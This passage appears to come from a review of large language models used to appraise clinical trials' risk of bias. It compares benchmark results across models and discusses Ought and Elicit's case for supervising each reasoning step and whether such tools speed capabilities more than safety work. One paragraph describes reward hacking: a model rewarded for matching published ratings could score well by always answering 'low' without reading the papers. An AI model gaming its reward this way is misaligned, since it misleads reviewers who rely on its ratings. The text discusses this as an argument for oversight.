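If appraisal depends on general reasoning ability, more capable models should be better at it. Some results support this. ChatGPT-5 agreed with reviewers much more often than ChatGPT-4o did in Nagao and Kawakita's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the four proprietary models in LogiMed-RoB, had the highest accuracy and gave the fewest wrong ratings after finding the right sentences.

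Other results do not fit the idea that better general reasoning makes a model better at judging studies. GPT 5.1 was less accurate than Llama 4 Maverick once the flowcharts were in code. In the test by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, the commercial models' κ values were only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than those of the downloadable models in the five domains shown above. In MedEvidence, the benchmark of Cochrane conclusions, accuracy hardly improved with model size beyond about 70 billion parameters.

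Training models to reason step by step does not reliably improve their judgments. ChatGPT o3 had the lowest agreement (κ) on RoB 2 of the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested, and reasoning training did not consistently help in MedEvidence. Huang and colleagues instead prompted three models to reason step by step. Among cases with the right evidence, the share of wrong ratings fell from 26.2% to 24.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 but rose slightly for Qwen3 32B and Gemini 3 Flash.

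These comparisons could miss a real improvement, because human ratings are least reliable on the questions where reasoning should help most. Suppose half the questions in a test are factual and half need judgement, and each has two possible answers. Reviewers, an older model and a newer model are each right on 95% of the factual questions. On the judgement questions, reviewers are right 65% of the time, the older model 60% and the newer model 80%. The reviewers' and models' mistakes are independent of each other.

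| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on judgement questions | 60% | 80% |
| Agrees with reviewers on judgement questions | 53% | 59% |
| Agrees with reviewers on all questions | 72% | 75% |

A 20-point gain in judgement raises the overall score by three points, a change that most of the tests were too small to detect. The tests could therefore have missed such a gain, though this is not evidence that current models have made one.

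Tests with confirmed errors avoid this problem and show much larger differences between models. In Son and colleagues' test, o3 found about twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than three times as many as any other model. The top two are both reasoning models, but many of those errors were in equations and proofs, where step-by-step reasoning obviously helps, so the result may not apply to clinical trials.

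A more direct test would use only questions such as whether missing data probably depended on the outcome. Several independent teams would answer these questions for the same trials, and researchers would score models only on answers where the teams agreed. If more capable models did clearly better than less capable ones on these questions, but no better on factual questions, that would be good evidence that appraisal draws on general reasoning.

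### Using general ability without adding to it

Even if good appraisal requires general reasoning ability, building an appraisal tool need not make AI more capable in general. A developer can send papers to an existing model and run the flowcharts in ordinary code. This doesn't change the model's abilities, and neither does optimising prompts, as Li, Mathrani and Susnjak did. Fine-tuning does change a model, but training GPT-3.5 on a 27-item checklist and TRoB-1 on risk-of-bias ratings taught each model a single narrow skill.

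Elicit's founders, Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller, describe their work in similar terms in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast. Stuhlmüller contrasts training a foundation model, a large general model that others can build on, with Elicit's approach, which he describes as "scaffolding such that we can deploy powerful models to good ends". Byun says they break research into the steps an expert would take and train AI systems to do each one reliably.

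The distinction is not always sharp. A method for breaking down hard questions may work just as well outside literature reviews, and a company could use people's corrections to train a more general model. A successful tool also brings money to the developers of the models it runs on. How much a tool adds to general capability depends on whether its makers train a model and on what they do with their methods and data.

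### The case for supervising each step

Elicit began at Ought, a non-profit machine learning laboratory whose mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". In a post about its plans for 2022 and beyond, Ought argues for building AI systems out of steps people can understand and supervise, rather than training a whole system on its final results alone.

One reason is that final results are often unavailable. Nobody can wait decades to learn whether a long-range forecast was right before using it to train a model. Appraisal has a similar problem, since nobody knows for certain whether missing patients biased a particular trial. A developer who trained a model to match published ratings would also teach it the reviewers' mistakes. People who supervise the steps can check whether the model counted the dropouts correctly and whether its reason for suspecting bias makes sense.

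Ought also argues that systems trained on results may learn to score well without doing what people want, and that this could be catastrophic with very powerful systems. On a smaller scale, if most published ratings of studies are "low", a model rewarded for matching them could do well by ignoring the papers and always answering "low". Ought's third argument is that people should develop the alternative early, because switching methods would be hard once the whole field relied on training by results.

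Supervision is difficult when the supervisor has less information than the system. According to Latent Space's interview, the founders studied this problem in 2018 and 2019, before suitable models existed, by having people stand in for advanced AI. One person read a whole text, and a second person who had seen less of it evaluated the first person's work. A reviewer who checks a model's rating without reading the full trial is in much the same position as the second person.

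In Ought's roadmap, appraisal was an early step towards something much broader:

1. Elicit would read full papers, extract evidence, judge how robust the methods were and help researchers examine the assumptions behind a result.
2. It would then support other research tasks, such as evaluating possible projects and breaking down research questions.
3. Over time, it would become a general-purpose assistant for "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions".

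Elicit has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, but its systematic review workflow still has no separate step for judging studies' methods.

### Could this path speed up AI itself?

One objection to the last step of the roadmap is that a tool able to reason well about evidence and plans in any field could also help people build more powerful AI. This objection does not apply to a program such as RobotReviewer. A commenter on Ought's post asked whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research, and whether it would make careless or less altruistic organisations more competent. The commenter suggested putting less weight on a widely used product and more on designing safe systems.

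Ought replied that it expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, even if it contributed something to AI capabilities. It thought Elicit would help people think more carefully about such risks and encourage developers to build systems that are easier to supervise. It argued that if Elicit were useful enough to have a large effect on capabilities research, it should be very useful for safety research too. Ought planned to favour safety researchers but admitted it was not yet doing this very well. It also said it would be surprised if Elicit added much to capabilities compared with organisations working directly on them.

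Even if both kinds of research would benefit, one could benefit more than the other. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and a tool makes each of them 10% more productive. Capabilities research gains the equivalent of 100 people and safety research gains ten. The tool could still reduce risk overall if the safety work mattered much more per person, or if safety researchers used the tool far more, but both claims need evidence. The commenter also doubted that better planning would make important organisations more careful, because few of them seem to care enough about such risks even when they can foresee them.

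Ought's last point is stronger for a tool that only appraises studies. Code that applies RoB 2's flowcharts, or a model that extracts the number of dropouts, is of little use to anyone building a more powerful general model. The objection applies more strongly to methods for open-ended reasoning, which the hardest appraisal questions also seem to need. A developer who wants to limit that risk could use an existing model for the factual questions, run the rules in code and leave the remaining judgements to reviewers, but this would save reviewers less time.
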